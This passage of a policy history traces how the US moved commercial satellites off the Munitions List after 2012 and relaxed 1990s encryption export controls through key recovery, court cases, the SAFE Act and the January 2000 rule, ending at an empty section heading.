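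The endorsement was therefore conditional on Commerce presuming denial for every country under a US arms embargo and dropping the de minimis allowance for them. The departments also pointed out gaps in the sanctions Congress imposed after Tiananmen. Those sanctions stopped China from launching an American satellite without a presidential waiver, but they would not stop it from buying a Commerce-controlled satellite already in orbit.

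The evidence was strongest for exports to allies. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 license applications for satellite parts going to 36 countries the government considered close partners. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and 4 percent with conditions. Only 0.3 percent, or about six applications, were denied or returned for missing information. We can infer little from these figures about riskier destinations, and officials learn who is buying even when they approve every license. But with so few denials, it is hard to argue that individual review was catching many dangerous sales to allies.

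The report also describes a case in which the old control worked. China had recently tried to buy a complete European constellation of imaging satellites, but the ITAR's re-export rules blocked the sale because the satellites contained American technology. The departments proposed keeping that technology on the Munitions List.

The departments were more critical of the 1998 law's monitoring rules, which depended on where a launch took place. For some launches in Russia, the satellite maker had to pay for guarding a specially made table that had held the satellite, even after workers had attached the satellite to the rocket. Yet the law did not require monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed modifying a Russian engine for a new American rocket. The departments asked Congress to let Defense choose what to monitor based on risk and charge companies for the monitoring.

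### From Berman's bill to the defense act

Howard Berman, a California Democrat, had introduced a separate bill on November 1, 2011, to return the decision to the President. *Export Controls*, a chronology by the Satellite Industry Association, reports that 19 representatives eventually co-sponsored it. The bill did not pass, but on May 17, 2012, a month after the final risk assessment, the House added a satellite amendment with similar language to the annual defense authorization bill.

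The amendment's sponsors included Buck McKeon, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith, its senior Democrat. The committee had removed a satellite provision from another bill in 2002. Its members had reason to listen to the Pentagon, whose analysts had concluded in 1997 that Hughes and Loral had harmed national security. A Pentagon endorsement let legislators support the change without appearing to put sales ahead of defense. The State Department also needed the Pentagon's agreement to remove satellites from the list.

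The endorsement was not entirely independent. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had publicly called for export control reform in April 2010, and both departments served a President who wanted it. The report probably persuaded Congress more by showing that the military would accept the result than by settling the technical question. It also included draft regulations, so legislators could see what they would be allowing.

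Industry groups had campaigned for the change throughout. SIA issued press releases when Berman introduced his bill, when the House passed the defense bill and when Senator Michael Bennet introduced a companion bill on May 21. AIA published its estimate of lost revenue the same year. But satellite makers had complained in much the same way since at least 2001, so lobbying alone does not explain why Congress acted in 2012.

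The Senate passed its own defense bill on December 4, 2012, without a satellite provision. Negotiators from the two chambers did not agree to include one in the final bill until December 18. Both chambers passed that bill by wide margins within three days, and President Obama signed it on January 2, 2013.

### What Congress gave back and what it kept

Section 1261 repealed section 1513 of the 1998 act, which had required the government to treat satellites as munitions. The repeal let the President start the ordinary process for transferring satellites between the lists, subject to several extra conditions, but did not itself transfer any. *Congress authorizes easing of U.S. export controls applicable to commercial communications satellites* (Segal and Propst, 2013) summarizes those conditions for exporters.

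Before removing a satellite or part from the Munitions List, the President had to determine that doing so was in the national security interest and complete an interagency review. He also had to set up a way to monitor how foreign buyers used satellites exported under Commerce's rules, and to report to Congress on whether the remaining controls worked. SpaceNews reported that negotiators had already softened the reporting duties in an earlier version of the bill.

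Congress banned exports of satellites and related items to China, North Korea and any country the State Department designates as a state sponsor of terrorism. *Satellite Controls* (Liang 2012) notes that the ban covers transfers through third countries. The President can waive the ban in the national interest. For other countries under a comprehensive arms embargo, Congress set a presumption of denial.

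The restrictions made the repeal easier to support, because members of Congress could vote for it without voting to allow satellite sales to China. They also meant that only Congress could end the ban on those sales. Under the licensing policy the departments had recommended, officials could later have relaxed the rules by regulation.

The rest took 22 months. The departments published proposed rules on May 24, 2013, and then had to consider public comments, agree on final text and notify Congress. The law requires 30 days' notice before a transfer, but Segal and Propst expected notification to take at least 60 days because officials consult the committees informally first. They thought it could take longer if influential members objected, so the committees have some leverage even without a formal vote. Segal and Propst expected satellites to leave the Munitions List in late 2013 at the earliest,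 about a year before they did.

### One satellite moves to entry 9A515

The departments issued the rules on May 13, 2014. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, created four entries known together as 9x515. 9A515 covers spacecraft and their parts, 9B515 covers the equipment for making and testing them, 9D515 covers the software, and 9E515 covers the technology, meaning the technical knowledge needed to design or build them.

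Suppose an American company was building a communications satellite for a German operator, which planned to launch it from French Guiana. Until the new rules took effect, the satellite was in Category XV of the Munitions List. To classify it under the new rules, the company had to check that the satellite contained no classified components and had none of the military functions listed in the revised category. If it met both conditions, it belonged in 9A515.

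The change happened in two stages. Radiation-hardened microcircuits, the chips built to survive in space, moved to Commerce on June 27, 2014, and most other items followed on November 10. Satellites themselves were still controlled as munitions between the two dates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) announced that in many cases Commerce, rather than State, could license a satellite that contained Munitions List parts. The 1996 rules had treated satellites the same way. Without this provision, the see-through rule could have undone much of the transfer to Commerce.

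| What happens to the satellite | Before November 10, 2014 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The company exports it for the German operator | State license | Often no individual license, under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception |
| Engineers discuss its design with the operator | State-approved technical assistance agreement | Usually no such agreement |
| The contract is worth $100 million or more, the threshold for buyers in NATO countries | Notice to Congress | No notice under the munitions rules |
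| American engineers help the launch company | State approval | State approval |
| The operator resells it to a Brazilian company | State approval | Commerce license |
| A Chinese company wants to buy it | State ordinarily refuses | Banned by statute |

The end of the technical assistance agreements probably mattered more to most exporters than the end of the hardware license, because the agreements had caused long delays. Segal and Propst expected the transfer to largely eliminate these agreements for communications satellites.

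The exporter still had to meet the exception's conditions, including a written promise from the German operator, and had to register with State if it made other munitions. The launch-monitoring rules of the 1998 act also remained in force, because Congress had repealed only the section that put satellites on the Munitions List. Exports to Canada needed no license, and Commerce would review applications for most other countries outside the 36 partners with a presumption of approval.

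The State Department tried to spare makers of military satellites a second license application. In 2013 it proposed that a single State license also cover Commerce-controlled parts intended for a spacecraft still on the Munitions List (reproduced in Cowing, 2013, *ITAR Amendment*).

American parts suppliers gained the most from the de minimis rule. A European satellite builder could now use some American parts and sell the finished satellite to most countries without a US license. China was an exception. The departments wrote in 2012 that sending China a European satellite with even one American connector specially designed for satellites would require a US license, which officials would presumptively deny. A builder that wanted to use Chinese rockets therefore had as much reason as before to avoid American parts.

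### What happened to licenses and market share

By the end of 2016, license applications to State in the satellite category had fallen by 81.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statistics of Licensing under Export Control Reform*. This was the largest fall for any category in the wider list reform. But many of the same exports now needed a Commerce license, and the figure does not include those applications.

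BIS's figures for Commerce licenses combine satellites with other transferred items, but they give a rough idea of how much licensing work moved from State to Commerce. Across all 15 revised categories, State received 2,347 fewer applications a month. In the 13 months to December 2016, Commerce approved an average of 1,095 licenses a month for transferred military and space items, a little under half as many. The comparison is imperfect because one figure counts applications and the other approvals, but it suggests that a large part of the licensing disappeared rather than moving to Commerce.

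Exporters relied on individual licenses more than the 2012 plan might suggest. Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea were the three largest destinations for Commerce licenses in these categories, though all three were among the 36 countries eligible for the exception. BIS did not explain why, but some of the items may not have qualified for the exception, and some companies may have preferred getting a license to collecting promises from every buyer.

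There is much less evidence that the transfer helped American companies win back customers. By Hoffner's count, the US share of satellite manufacturing revenue had recovered by 2013, so the 2014 rules cannot have caused that recovery. Crediting them with a later gain would require evidence that foreign customers ordered more American satellites than they would have under the ITAR.

That is hard to show because of SpaceX. Ars Technica's *Trump's space transportation policy calls for new spaceport on federal land* (2026) counts 176 attempted orbital launches from American soil in 2025, nearly ten times as many as in 2013. SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 rocket made 165 orbital flights in 2025, most of them carrying satellites for the company's own Starlink internet service. SpaceX builds these satellites and launches them from the United States, so a count of American satellites includes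 thousands that no foreign customer ordered.

The transfer does not explain the new rockets' success either, since launch vehicles stayed on the Munitions List. The rockets may even have helped American satellite makers in a way that looks like an effect of the reform, because the main attraction of an ITAR-free satellite had been a cheaper launch in China, which mattered less once American launches became cheap and frequent.

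Foreign companies still advertise products as ITAR-free. In CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, written after August 2026, Sean Wilson, a former White House space official who now runs a company, describes these companies as part of growing competition from countries that want their own space industries. He partly blames outdated American rules for this competition. But a government that wants to make its own satellites may support local suppliers regardless of American rules, so looser controls would probably not win back all of this business.

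### Revisions since 2014

State issued its 2014 rule as an interim one, explaining that the limits for remote sensing satellites needed more analysis. SIA had submitted additional comments on remote sensing. In January 2017 the departments revised the limits, and State raised its aperture limit for most optical satellites from 0.35 to 0.50 meters. Commerce took over the satellites between those two sizes but required a license to export them to any country.

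In March 2019, both departments asked the public for ideas on further changes. The effort stalled until the White House revived it in 2023. On October 17, 2024, the departments released four rules. The Office of Space Commerce's *New Space Export Control Rules Offer Regulatory Relief* (2024) lists two that changed the regulations and two that were only proposals.

The first change dropped the license requirement for certain remote sensing and servicing spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom (Federal Register, 2024). The second dropped the requirement for less sensitive spacecraft parts going to more than 40 allies and partners, Thomson Reuters reported, and broadened exceptions for cooperation with NASA. Commerce could make both changes itself because the items were already on its list.

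The two proposals concerned items that were still on the Munitions List. State suggested moving off it spacecraft that can refuel others or avoid collisions on their own, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Commerce proposed a new license exception for commercial space activities, which would cover certain space agency programs, space tourism and research. Wilson writes that companies objected that State's draft set arbitrary limits on American firms where foreign competitors already sold comparable products, such as radar and infrared data.

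Commerce's exception was still a proposal in February 2026, the Daily Journal reported. In June, BIS sent another interim rule on space exports to the White House budget office for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). BIS had not published the rule by early December.

The government also loosened space controls for particular countries. On December 30, 2025, State finalized an ITAR exemption for much defense trade with Australia and the United Kingdom (DLA Piper, *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption*, 2026). In July 2026, Commerce moved the United Arab Emirates into the group of countries eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization, which can cover certain commercial satellites. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautioned that some private Emirati space companies would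 need BIS's approval to benefit, and that BIS had not yet defined the approval process.

Export controls on rockets have been harder to loosen because rockets can also carry weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that limits exports of missiles and related equipment, sets a presumption of denial for some rocket technology. Wilson writes that American officials long treated this presumption as a flat refusal, even for close allies. Defense Daily's *Biden Memo Offers More Flexibility for Launch Vehicles, UAS* reported that President Biden eased this policy for certain launch vehicles in a classified memorandum.

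President Trump went further on August 20, 2026. In *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), he ordered State and Commerce to update their export controls within 120 days (by December 18, 2026), and every two years after that, to help American companies sell to allies and partners. The order concerns space transportation, so it may do little for satellites. The departments also need only make the changes they consider appropriate.

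## What wore down the encryption controls in the 1990s

No law required encryption to stay on the Munitions List (one later did for satellites), so the Clinton administration could have loosened the controls whenever its departments agreed. For most of the 1990s it instead offered to let companies export strong encryption if they built in a way for the government to read it. Industry and most foreign governments rejected the idea. In September 1999 the administration dropped the condition and announced that companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private buyers abroad.

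### The 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros, can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department treated almost all encryption products as munitions, with exceptions for products that only confirmed a user's identity or handled bank transactions. In 1992 it agreed with a software industry group to let mass-market programs with 40-bit keys move to the Commerce Department's list. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the test for these programs: State sent the company data and a key, and the company had to return the data correctly encrypted.

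Exporters of stronger encryption generally needed a State Department license. Banks and American-owned companies abroad could usually get one for their own communications, but software makers could not sell strong encryption to the foreign public. Americans could use any encryption at home, but most companies did not want to make separate versions for Americans and foreigners, so many sold the weaker encryption at home too.

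The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised State on these licenses. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to make companies show the government what they were making. The officials accepted that encryption would eventually reduce what they could intercept, but they wanted to postpone that. Analysts found important messages by searching huge volumes of unencrypted traffic. If most people encrypted their messages, even weakly, it would be much harder to pick out the ones worth reading.

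The FBI worried about criminals inside the United States. A court order let it tap a suspect's phone or seize a computer, but was useless if agents could not read what they collected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the administration doubted that it could directly restrict the products Americans used. Export controls gave it an indirect way to influence them.

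### What a longer key buys

If an encryption method has no hidden weakness, an attacker can only try keys until one works. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. The table shows how long it would take to try every key at 88 billion keys a second, the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built in 1998. On average, an attacker finds the right key after trying half of them.

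| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | About 120 billion billion years |

Experts had published similar calculations before anyone demonstrated such a machine in public. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated that a $400 circuit board could find a 40-bit key in about five hours. Two French graduate students had already found one in a few days, using idle computers at their school. For a 56-bit key, the paper estimated that a company with $300,000 would need 19 days with off-the-shelf chips, or 3 hours with custom ones. It recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

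The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had hired these experts, according to the IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). Their estimate for custom chips also understated security, since EFF's machine cost nearly as much as the one they described and would have needed almost five days on average to find a key. But they were right that 40 bits offered almost no protection. They also pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key, so a customer choosing between otherwise identical products had no reason to accept the weaker one.

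### The spare key

The administration first tried to solve the problem with the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, and two government agencies each held part of a spare key that could unlock them. The government adopted Clipper for its own sensitive calls, but industry objected strongly to the government holding the keys. In 1994 the administration agreed to work on a system in which private organizations would hold them. By 1996 it was calling the idea "key recovery", to emphasize that a spare key also helps owners who lose their own.

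President Clinton tied key recovery to export controls in Executive Order 13026, which he signed on November 15, 1996. The order and an accompanying memorandum moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list and left only encryption designed for military use with State. Under the rules Commerce published that December, companies could export products with key recovery at any key length. For two years they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a plan to develop it. Commerce renewed this permission every six months so that it could stop exports by a company that made no progress.

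Moving an item to the Commerce list normally gives exporters new rights, but Clinton withheld some of them for encryption. He gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption export policy. He also exempted encryption from the law that makes officials consider foreign availability, so exporters could not force Commerce to lift a control by proving that foreign companies sold the same thing. *Encryption*, a report by the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that ran the controls, quotes his explanation that examining foreign products in public or in court could reveal classified information.

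Key recovery failed mainly because customers gained too little from it. Businesses wanted spare keys for stored files, since an employee might lose a key. But the National Research Council committee pointed out in 1996 that hardly anyone needs a spare key for a phone call or a message in transit, and those were the communications the FBI and NSA wanted to access. Foreign customers also had reason to avoid a product that American officials could unlock. In a report updated in June 1998, cryptographers warned that key recovery would give outsiders a new way to get at data and would be expensive to build on the scale law enforcement wanted.

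The policy also needed other governments to require key recovery, because customers could otherwise buy from countries that did not. In 1997 the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed only that national policies "may" allow access to keys. That October the European Commission expressed strong reservations about requiring such access. Canada, Finland, Germany, France and Taiwan later announced that they would relax or abolish their key recovery rules.

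FBI Director Louis Freeh told a Senate committee in September 1997 that he wanted manufacturers to build key recovery into all encryption products. The House Intelligence Committee approved a similar requirement. Vice President Al Gore said the administration's policy had not changed, but Freeh's testimony gave opponents good reason to doubt that key recovery would stay voluntary. In 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley said the administration's policy was right but its implementation was a failure.

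### Exceptions for banks, then for 56-bit keys

The administration first loosened the rules for banks. In May 1997 it allowed exports of encryption with any key length for financial transactions. In 1998 it let companies export strong encryption without individual licenses to financial institutions in 45 countries, including the world's 100 largest banks. These changes probably hindered law enforcement little, because investigators with a court order can usually get records directly from a bank.

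On September 16, 1998, Gore announced a broader rollback. After a single review, companies could export 56-bit products without a plan for key recovery to every country except the seven that the United States considered supporters of terrorism. They could send stronger products to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to insurers, health organizations and online merchants in more than 40 countries. Exporters of key recovery products also no longer needed government approval for whoever held the spare keys, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Updates Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1998).

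The government was refusing few applications by then. In fiscal 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration received 1,753 applications for encryption exports. It approved 1,575, worth about $2 billion, and denied 13. It returned the other 165, worth about $378 million, without a decision. Like the satellite figures, these leave out sales that companies never tried to make.

### A committee report, product surveys and a broken code

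A May 1996 National Research Council report made it harder for officials to end the argument by citing secret evidence. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that people could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information. The committee recommended relaxing export controls gradually and keeping some of them. Under its proposal, products using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's 56-bit standard, could be exported freely. Approved companies could have stronger products if they promised to hand over decrypted information in response to lawful requests.

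The administration was slow to follow this advice. In December 1996 it allowed 56-bit exports but made the key recovery plan a condition, which the committee had not recommended. It dropped that condition only in September 1998. By then the recommendation was out of date, because it relied on the committee's expectation that DES would be "good enough" for most uses for another decade.

In July 1998, EFF broke a DES message in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days and had taken tens of thousands of computers. EFF's machine cost less than $250,000 and took less than a year to build. The group wanted to disprove government claims that breaking one message would take months and a multimillion-dollar network of computers. It published the machine's design only on paper, because putting it online might have violated the export controls. EFF (1999) reported that it and a worldwide team broke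 another DES message in nearly 23 hours in January 1999.

These tests made 56 bits useless as a long-term compromise. When Gore freed 56-bit exports two months after the first test, industry groups replied that people had already broken such keys and that customers needed stronger ones. The tests may not have changed what the NSA could do. Blaze and colleagues had estimated that an intelligence agency with $300 million could find a DES key in 12 seconds. If the NSA could do this, it gave up little by letting 56-bit products go abroad, which may help explain why the administration freed them a year before anything stronger.

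Surveys of foreign products supported a different argument, that the controls hurt American companies without keeping strong encryption from anyone. In December 1997 the security company Trusted Information Systems counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

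The Bureau of Export Administration disputed what such counts proved. A 1995 study by Commerce and the NSA had found that claims of widespread foreign availability were inaccurate, and the bureau argued that American products were generally better and still dominated the world market. It had a point, since the surveys counted products without showing how many people bought them. But it also admitted that few customers checked the quality of the encryption before buying, and that some foreign sellers used the American controls in their marketing. The same study had also found that controls limited the American market share in 14 countries and had little or no effect in 7, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

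Estimates of the economic damage were less reliable. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that existing policy would cost the US economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. Most categories in the estimate were indirect effects, such as slower growth in industries that relied on encryption.

Companies also found a way around the rules. The American firm Network Associates owned Pretty Good Privacy, a 128-bit program that it could not export. In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had written its own version from a published book. The controls did not cover books, and Network Associates gave no technical help, so it believed it had broken no law. The case showed how little the controls could do once a method was in print, though it didn't prove that foreigners could copy every American product so easily.

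### Three court cases about source code

Exporters could rarely challenge a licensing decision in court, so three of them argued that the controls violated the First Amendment. All three wanted to distribute source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Because a computer can translate source code into a working program, the judges disagreed about whether it was more like speech or more like a machine.

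Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a book containing encryption source code and a diskette with the same code. The State Department allowed the book but refused the diskette. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington, DC, dismissed his lawsuit. The judge held that courts could not review the department's decision to call the diskette a munition. He also found that the government was regulating the diskette because it would help foreigners encrypt their messages, and that this was a lawful reason unrelated to the ideas in the code. When the Commerce Department took over encryption export controls, the appeals court sent the case back to the district court, which later ordered a hearing on whether the diskette really differed from the printed code.

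Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student when he sued for the right to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing rules were unconstitutional. In August 1997 she ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's new rules. On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision 2–1. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought most people used encryption source code to protect their messages, not to express ideas.

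FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the ruling, if it stood, would force the administration and Congress to reconsider their whole approach to the controls. But on September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. After the rules changed in January 2000, Commerce told Bernstein that he could post his code. He continued his challenge in an amended complaint in January 2002, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

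Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a textbook chapter containing code but needed licenses for the programs. He lost in an Ohio federal court in 1998, where the judge considered source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down the controls, but told the lower court to examine the new rules and said that national security might still justify some regulation.

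Only Bernstein's victory could have influenced the September 1999 decision, since Karn had lost and Junger won his appeal later. The government had already asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider and might have won. The ruling also depended on the special status of source code, while companies mostly sold finished programs, so it put more direct pressure on the rules for publishing code than on those for commercial sales.

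### The SAFE Act

In February 1999 Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, introduced H.R. 850, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act. It would have given Commerce sole authority over nonmilitary encryption and ended the license requirement for many products after a 15-day review. It would also have required Commerce to allow exports of strong encryption for nonmilitary use if foreign companies sold comparable products without effective restrictions, restoring the foreign availability test that Clinton had removed in 1996. The bill eventually had 258 co-sponsors, well over half the House.

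Five committees approved versions of the bill, but two of the versions reversed its purpose. The Judiciary Committee did not change its export provisions, while the Commerce and International Relations committees kept the looser controls but added more grounds for refusing exports. The Armed Services Committee replaced the bill with one that let the President block any encryption export on national security grounds, without court review. The Intelligence Committee's version gave him similar powers, although it would have made products of up to 64 bits eligible for a license exception. The Rules Committee received all five versions in July and had to choose which one the House would debate.

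The Senate was moving in the same direction. In 1997 John McCain had sponsored a bill close to the administration's policy, but in April 1999 he introduced one that would have freed products with keys of up to 64 bits immediately and, by 2002, products using the government's planned successor to DES, which had keys of at least 128 bits. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in June.

Neither chamber voted on these bills. But by September, RCR Wireless reported that the full House would probably consider the SAFE Act that fall, so the administration had a reason to act quickly if it wanted to choose which controls would survive.

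### The case for keeping the controls

Defenders of the controls accepted that some criminals and foreign governments would get strong encryption anyway. They argued that most people used whatever came with ordinary products, so slowing the spread of strong encryption would still leave many messages readable. Criminals had kept using telephones for decades even though they knew the police could tap them. A drug cartel might write its own encryption, but it would still have to deal with banks and airlines, and investigators could learn something from those contacts.

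This was a reasonable case for delay, and the National Research Council committee partly accepted it. The committee thought the controls had worked fairly well for hardware and that relaxing them would reduce what American intelligence could read. It still supported relaxing them because it expected strong encryption to spread anyway and did not want foreign companies to become the main suppliers. If they did, the government would have less influence over the products people used and know less about how they worked.

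The Pentagon also had its own reasons to want strong commercial encryption. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, a September 1999 report to the President by four senior officials (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), states that 95 percent of the Defense Department's communications used public circuits or commercial hardware and software. The department therefore depended on the security of the same products that its intelligence agencies wanted to be able to break.

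### What the security agencies got in September 1999

On September 16, 1999, the administration announced that it would allow exports of encryption of any key length to companies and individuals everywhere except the seven countries it listed as supporters of terrorism. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told reporters that his department had written the first draft of the strategy. He denied that the new policy was a relaxation and called it "a very different approach" (White House, *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, 1999).

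The security agencies kept three controls. Companies had to submit each product for a technical review before exporting it. They also had to report many of their exports afterwards, which Hamre said would help the agencies develop tools for reading encrypted messages. Finally, the government could still block sales of the strongest specialized products to foreign governments and militaries. When a reporter asked why this last control remained, Daley mentioned foreign policy, and Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it."

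Hamre said he had opposed the bills in Congress because they removed a "meaningful" technical review and reporting on exports. That was not quite fair to the SAFE Act, which included a review. But the review would have lasted at most 15 days and checked only that a product worked as its maker described. The NSA could learn much more about foreign use of encryption from the administration's version.

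Law enforcement got less from the new export policy. The administration sent Congress a bill to protect spare decryption keys held by outside companies, keep the government's decryption methods secret in court, and authorize $80 million over four years for an FBI center to help investigators with encryption. An early draft would have let agents search for keys without telling the suspect at the time, but the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) confirmed that the bill no longer included this power. Attorney General Janet Reno said that the bill gave law enforcement no new authority to obtain evidence. She also admitted that more criminals and terrorists would use encryption as a result of the policy. No member of that Congress introduced the bill.

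The NSA did better than the FBI partly because Commerce could put what the NSA wanted into regulations. The rules of January 2000 included all three controls the NSA had sought. The FBI needed new legislation to get what it wanted, and the administration loosened exports without waiting for that legislation.

### Why the administration gave way

Participants and commentators disagreed about what caused the decision. Hamre denied that pressure from companies had driven the change. Reno credited a year of talks with industry, which had suggested the FBI center. Richard Guida, a federal computer security official, said in Nextgov's *White House shifts encryption strategy* (1999) that the decision "recognized market realities". The technology site CIOL pointed to lobbying that was hurting the Democrats before the 2000 election. Some legal commentators gave much of the credit to Bernstein's case.

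McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, doubted that the coming House vote was enough to explain the policy change, because opponents could have blocked the bill in the Senate and Clinton had threatened a veto. He suggested that Gore's presidential campaign might have mattered, or that the agencies had accepted looser export controls in return for a provision keeping their decryption methods secret. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the administration's decision to issue the new export rules even though Congress had not acted on that provision.

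McCullagh was right that the SAFE Act was far from certain to become law. Even if every co-sponsor had voted to override a veto, they would have fallen 32 votes short of two-thirds of a full House. But a veto would have been awkward for Gore, who wanted support from the technology industry. The agencies also took the bill seriously. Hamre had asked the chairmen of the House Armed Services and Intelligence committees to protect his department from it, and both committees had rewritten it.

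Pressure from Congress probably best explains why the administration relaxed the controls in 1999. Strong foreign products had been available for years, and the administration had resisted the argument that this justified looser controls since at least 1996. The breaking of DES showed that 56-bit keys were too weak, but the administration could have responded by raising the limit somewhat. A bill with majority support in the House gave it a reason to compromise while it could still set the terms.

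The market mattered more in the long run because it produced that majority. As business moved onto the internet, banks, retailers and software companies needed strong encryption, and so did the Pentagon. Key recovery was the administration's best hope of providing it while keeping access to their messages. Once key recovery failed, the government had to choose between weak products that customers would increasingly reject and strong ones whose messages it might not be able to read.

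## What the encryption rule of January 2000 changed and what it left in place

On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department wrote the policy announced in September 1999 into its regulations. American companies could sell encryption of any strength to almost any private buyer abroad once the government had reviewed the product. The department did this by expanding a license exception called ENC, so encryption stayed on the Commerce list and officials could attach conditions to its export. They have since dropped many of these conditions, but others still applied in 2026.

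The government had denied few license applications under the old system. In fiscal 1999 it processed 1,749 applications for encryption exports, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). It approved 1,517, worth about $3.7 billion, denied 20, worth about $13 million, and returned the other 212 without a decision. Companies therefore stood to gain mainly from no longer having to apply for each sale, and from making sales they had not thought worth an application.

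### One review for each product

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) required a company to submit each product once for a technical review. The company sent one copy of the request to Commerce and another to an "encryption request coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. It had to list the product's encryption methods and key lengths. It also had to explain what the product did to data before and after encrypting it and how it stopped users from changing the encryption. If the company heard no objection within 30 days, it could export to private buyers. It could later lengthen the keys without another review, as long as a company official certified that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

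Foreign governments could buy only what the rule called "retail" products, unless the seller got a license. To qualify, a product had to be widely available, for example in shops or by download. It also had to work without much help from the seller, and customers could not easily change its encryption or have it customized. High-end routers and other equipment for large networks did not qualify.

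The rule defined "government" fairly narrowly. The definition included ministries, local authorities, state research institutes and state-owned arms makers, but left out banks, schools, hospitals, telephone companies and most state-owned factories. Commerce said it might look favorably even on government buyers if the use was civil, such as tax collection or pensions.

Software with an "open cryptographic interface", which let customers add their own encryption, still needed a license for nearly all foreign buyers. The NSA could review such a product and still not know what encryption its users would eventually run.

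Programmers who published source code got the easiest terms. Code that anyone could obtain and use without paying a royalty needed no review. The programmer only had to email the government a copy of the code or its web address by the time of publication. Putting code online did not count as knowingly exporting it to a barred country, even though people there could download it. The Bureau of Export Administration expected these terms to cover most open-source software, according to its fact sheet *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000).

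Sellers of encryption stronger than 64 bits had to report many of their exports twice a year, naming the distributor or direct buyer and the quantity. They did not have to report free downloads, retail sales to individual consumers or products designed only for financial transactions. The license exception did not cover Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, and separate embargoes applied to Serbia and Taliban-controlled parts of Afghanistan.

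### A 128-bit browser before and after the rule

Suppose an American company gave away a web browser online in 1999. Under the 1998 rules, it could offer a 56-bit version almost everywhere, but it needed individual licenses to export the 128-bit version to anyone outside favored groups such as banks and online merchants. An ordinary user in Brazil or Germany got the weaker browser, and the company had to take precautions against unauthorized foreign downloads of the stronger one.

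After January 14, 2000, the control on encryption exports depended on the type of product and the buyer, and much less on the length of the key. A company whose 56-bit browser the government had already reviewed could offer a 128-bit version to private users in Brazil and Germany after certifying by letter that only the key length had changed. At first its website had to turn away foreign government addresses, such as those ending in ".gov" or ".mil". The company could drop that check if Commerce classified the browser as retail, which was likely, since the rule listed free downloads as an example of retail products. A Chinese ministry could then use the browser, but an American company still needed a license to sell that ministry a high-end router, even one with the same 128-bit encryption.

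Industry welcomed the rule but disliked its complexity. Schwartz (2000), in *U.S. Eases Encryption Export Rules*, quoted a Sun Microsystems executive who called the rule "a whole lot better" but "still more complex than I'd like to see". Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, doubted that a lone programmer could manage the review process. He also thought the rule left some free speech concerns unresolved.

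Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had promoted the SAFE Act with Goodlatte, told Schwartz that the rule did much of what the bill was meant to do and that pushing the bill further would be a mistake. This suited the security agencies, because a statute would have given exporters rights that Commerce could not take away. Commerce had issued the rule without a vote in Congress and took public comments only after it took effect.

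### Easier terms for Europe and other allies

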